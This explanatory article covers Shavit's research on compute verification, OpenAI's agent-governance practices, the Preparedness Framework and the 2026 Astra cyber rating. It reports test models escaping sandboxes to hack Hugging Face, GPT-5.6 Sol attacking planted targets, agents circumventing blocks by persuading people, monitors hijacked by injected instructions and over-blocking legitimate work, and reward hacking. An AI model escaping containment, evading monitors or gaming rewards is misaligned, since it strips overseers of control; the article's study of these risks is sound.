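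Researchers have also made progress on repeating calculations exactly. *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) describes calculations that give identical results down to the last bit. If developers trained models this way, a Verifier could demand an exact match when it repeats part of a run. Many of the same researchers developed Verde, a system for customers who rent computing power from companies they don't trust. The customer gives the same job to several providers and gets the correct result if at least one is honest (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2025, *Verde*). In *Verde Verification System In Production*, the company Gensyn says the system is in use. Verde doesn't solve the treaty problem, because a developer hiding a forbidden run would not also give the job to an honest provider.

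Some researchers now want to start with the easier task of confirming that chips are only running existing models, not training new ones. That could help enforce a complete pause on training. Lui (2026) warns against relying on this alone in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, because checking the training itself, though harder, would allow some training to continue. In 2023, Shavit also looked for a way to stop dangerous projects without stopping useful ones.

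A less technical proposal is for companies to log all their compute use by purpose and for auditors to check the logs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic version would not withstand serious attempts to cheat, but they estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

Nobody appears to have built Shavit's complete system, and engineers are only starting to test parts of the newer systems. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met in San Francisco to discuss the field. According to the organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), many of the methods were not ready for large-scale use, and checking the training process was still a topic for future research.

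*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published by Amodo, describes two pilots under way, as reported by their developers. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the calculations to check them. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification methods on H100 servers against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures.

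## Work at OpenAI on AI agents and severe risks

At OpenAI, Shavit moved from studying how outsiders can check a training run to studying what a company should do with a model once it has one. His main publication there, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (December 2023), is about AI systems that pursue complex goals over many steps with limited direct supervision. It proposes seven practices for keeping such systems safe and making someone accountable for the harm they cause. Shavit led the paper with Sandhini Agarwal and Miles Brundage, and the 13 other authors included Steven Adler, Cullen O'Keefe and Rosie Campbell.

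### Agents and the people responsible for them

No clear line separates an agent from an ordinary chatbot, so the paper treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the better it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". Four things count towards it:

- The difficulty and range of its goals. Answering questions about law and programming takes more than sorting texts into those two subjects.
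- The complexity of its surroundings. A program that plays every board game well copes with more than one that plays only chess.
- Its ability to adapt. Human customer-service staff can deal with a request nobody has made before, while a system that follows fixed rules can't.
- Its independence. Some cars can drive themselves in certain conditions, while others need a driver all the time.

Three parties influence what an agent does. The model developer trains the underlying model. The system deployer builds and runs the product, which includes writing its standing instructions and connecting it to tools. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal. One company can fill more than one of these roles, and companies can also share a role.

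In the paper's main example, a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer, deployer, user and airline can each blame the others, because each could have done something to prevent the purchase. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let the agent spend money, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent.

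Shavit and colleagues wanted at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated. They hoped society would agree on a baseline of good practice, so that after an accident it would be clear who had fallen short. They did not say how to divide responsibility between the parties, because the right split depends on the setting. For example, a doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital might bear more responsibility than a patient who uses a consumer app. A baseline alone therefore settles who is responsible only when just one party was careless.

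### Seven practices

Before anyone relies on an agent, the deployer or user should test whether it suits the task. One early deployer, building an agent to fix problems on Amazon's cloud service, tested its information-gathering, calculation and reasoning separately. But an agent can do well on each step and still often fail at the whole task. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Shavit and colleagues saw few better options than testing complete tasks in realistic conditions, and they expected some rare situations to escape any test.

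Some actions are too important to leave to an agent, such as making a large, irreversible payment. Deployers should require the user's approval for these and block others completely, such as controlling weapons. But people who have to approve many actions quickly may stop thinking about them, and a capable agent could find a way around a block. For example, an agent that can send email could persuade someone to do what it is blocked from doing.

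Developers should also give agents sensible defaults for preferences that users don't state. For example, an agent helping someone bake a cake should assume that they would rather not spend money. The agent can ask when it is unsure, but constant questions are annoying and the answers may be private. Knowing more about users doesn't guarantee better behaviour, since some models use that knowledge to tell people what they want to hear.

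Users can catch mistakes more easily if they can see what an agent is doing. Deployers could show them a log of its actions and its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes out. If the log includes messages from other agents, a user might notice that another agent is trying to manipulate their own. But the written reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its decision, and few people will read thousands of words about every action.

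A second AI system could read the agent's records and check its actions against the user's goals. It might also spot changes to an image that are invisible to people but meant to mislead the agent. Using the agent's own model as the monitor can double the running cost, while a smaller model may miss what a more capable agent does. A malicious instruction that hijacks the agent could also hijack the monitor when it reads the same text. The stored records create privacy risks, and authoritarian governments could use monitoring to control people.

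To deter people from using agents for crime, deployers could give each running agent an identifier linked to its user, much like a business registration. A bank could require this identifier before carrying out a transaction. The identifier could also include information about the chip running the agent, perhaps verified by the hardware, an idea close to Shavit's earlier proposal for monitoring training. But criminals would have strong reasons to forge identifiers. Identifiers also would not help the victim of a hacker who used an agent only to develop the attack, because the victim would never deal with the agent.

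Finally, users should always be able to turn an agent off, along with any other agents it has started. Suppose an agent has sent two of five invitations to a meeting when its user stops it. The agent should already have prepared a message telling the two guests that the meeting may not happen. If a user can't or won't stop a harmful agent, the deployer or the data centre could. They would need to know roughly what their customers' agents are doing, which again conflicts with privacy.

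Shavit and colleagues wrote that these practices would not be enough, even for the AI systems of 2023. They expected the hijacking of agents to be a serious problem but offered no practices for protecting against it. They listed open questions for each practice and announced with the paper that OpenAI was offering research grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for work on agents.

Other problems arise when many agents are in use. Companies may hand work to unreliable agents because their competitors have done so. Agents built on similar models may also fail at the same time. A lender whose chatbots fail 1% of the time needs only a few staff to take over, but those staff couldn't cope if every chatbot failed on the same day.

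### The practices in 2026

OpenAI has since used some of these practices for Astra, a model it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes testing, automatic monitoring and approval. A set of classifiers checks the model's reasoning and actions and stops anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues. Users therefore have fewer actions to approve, but they depend on the monitor to choose the right ones. OpenAI warned that the monitor could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

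Two of the practices are harder to find. When software uses Astra through OpenAI's API, a flagged task stops, and OpenAI describes no procedure for cleaning up the agent's unfinished work. It also describes no identifier that would let a shop or bank trace an agent to its user.

In their 2023 paper, Shavit and colleagues warned that existing sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software, might not contain highly capable agents. They also asked how a developer could test a sandbox without risking a real escape. This concern proved justified in mid-2026, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped over the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026).

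### Rules for frontier models

Five months before the agents paper, Shavit and 23 co-authors, led by the AI governance researcher Markus Anderljung, published *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). They argued that governments should regulate frontier models because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and the abilities then spread to other people. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and enforcement powers that might include licences. Developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it and monitor it afterwards. Most of the author list is alphabetical, so Shavit's place near the end doesn't indicate how much he contributed. Brundage and O'Keefe worked on both papers.

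The Preparedness Framework applies some of the same ideas inside one company. OpenAI first published it in December 2023 and updated it, with Shavit's help, in April 2025. It deals with "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tests its models in three areas and has set two thresholds for each:

| Area | High | Critical |
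|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering for a biological threat without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
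| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, or makes it several times faster than in 2024 for months on end |

If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, because such a model could do serious damage before anyone outside the company uses it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

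Critics of the 2025 update objected to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One company could then use another's carelessness to justify weakening its own safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The public announcement is a constraint because outsiders can see whether OpenAI makes one, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the other conditions.

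The update also removed persuasion from the list of tested risks. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through rules on how its models behave and how people may use them, and by investigating misuse.

European law now addresses some of the same risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company handles systemic risks under a code of practice linked to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI also keeps the Preparedness Framework, partly for measures that go beyond what the law requires.

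### The first Critical model

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rules in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached it. OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

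The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

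Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had also paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August.

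OpenAI has more mixed evidence that the safeguards work. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% got past Astra, leaving other filters to catch them. OpenAI also gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original setting, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a failure OpenAI already knew about, but weaker evidence about other kinds of failure.

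Meanwhile, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks. A company spokesperson denied the report. Constantin (2026) added the denial as an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and acknowledged not having asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

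The two accounts agree that senior staff lead the work on separate risks such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The accounts disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists, and so whether one group considers all the risks together. The Astra decision came a week after the reported change, so OpenAI could still find that a model was dangerous and delay it. Shavit had left in May, and neither account connects him with these decisions.

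### Public views

Shavit says his public comments on AI policy are his own and not OpenAI's. In 2022 he said that researchers and policymakers work on different time horizons, and in November 2023 he warned people who called AI's risks fake.

His fullest statement is a thread on X from December 2024, after OpenAI announced o3, a model that did far better than earlier ones on difficult reasoning tests. Many people had begun to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, might be close. He made five points, which Marketing AI Institute's *The AI Show Episode 129* summarised and partly quoted:

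- Everyone will probably have access to some form of superintelligence. He thought the computing power it required was modest compared with what the world would soon produce, so no country could count on denying it to others for ever. Societies would therefore need defences against misuse, such as faster repair of software flaws and monitoring of wastewater for pathogens.
- The corporate tax rate will become very important. If AI agents owned by companies do most of the work, governments will have to raise their money from those companies.
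- AI systems should not own assets. Otherwise companies run entirely by AI could outcompete those run by people and gradually take control of the economy. The law could prevent this by requiring humans to control every company.
- Laws on compute will be critical. Nobody can put an AI agent in jail, but whoever controls a data centre can decide what runs there.
- "Technical alignment of AGI is the ballgame." As more of the economy runs without direct human oversight, people will depend on AI agents actually pursuing human goals.

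Zvi Mowshowitz wrote the most detailed reply in *AI #96*, a newsletter on AI. He called it a good thread but objected that it described a world with superintelligence in which almost everything else stayed normal. In that world, companies still own their AI systems, governments still collect taxes and courts still enforce the law, all of which Shavit's tax proposal depends on. Mowshowitz also doubted that AI would take over the economy "gradually", and argued that the first country or company to build superintelligence might use it to stop others from building it.

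They agreed about alignment, though Mowshowitz thought solving it would still leave a serious problem. Even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, businesses that waited for human decisions would lose to those that didn't, so people could hand over control one decision at a time without any system disobeying them.

They also agreed that AI should not own property. In a later essay, *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz discusses Guive Assadi's proposal to give AI systems property rights so that they have something to lose, and therefore a reason to uphold the law. Mowshowitz replied that if AI systems invest better than people, they will end up with nearly all the capital even if everyone respects everyone else's property, and may then no longer need to respect human property. But Mowshowitz conceded that a ban would make it hard for AI agents to do business, and doubted that any law could stop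 them from gaining wealth in practice.

Shavit's first point also partly conflicts with the views of Brundage, his co-lead on the agents paper. On the day OpenAI announced o3, Brundage argued in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that security should be the top priority, because governments can't govern AI if they can't control where its weights go. Shavit expected very capable AI to spread anyway. The two views are compatible for a few years, since good security could delay the spread and give societies time to prepare, but they lead to different long-term plans.

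The thread also changes the purpose of controlling compute. In 2023 Shavit wanted governments to watch large training runs so that they could stop dangerous models from being built. If everyone will eventually have such models, governments also have to control what people run on their chips, which is far more intrusive. Mowshowitz noted that regulating training had been meant to avoid that intrusion.

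In March 2025, Shavit also commented on reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers intended.
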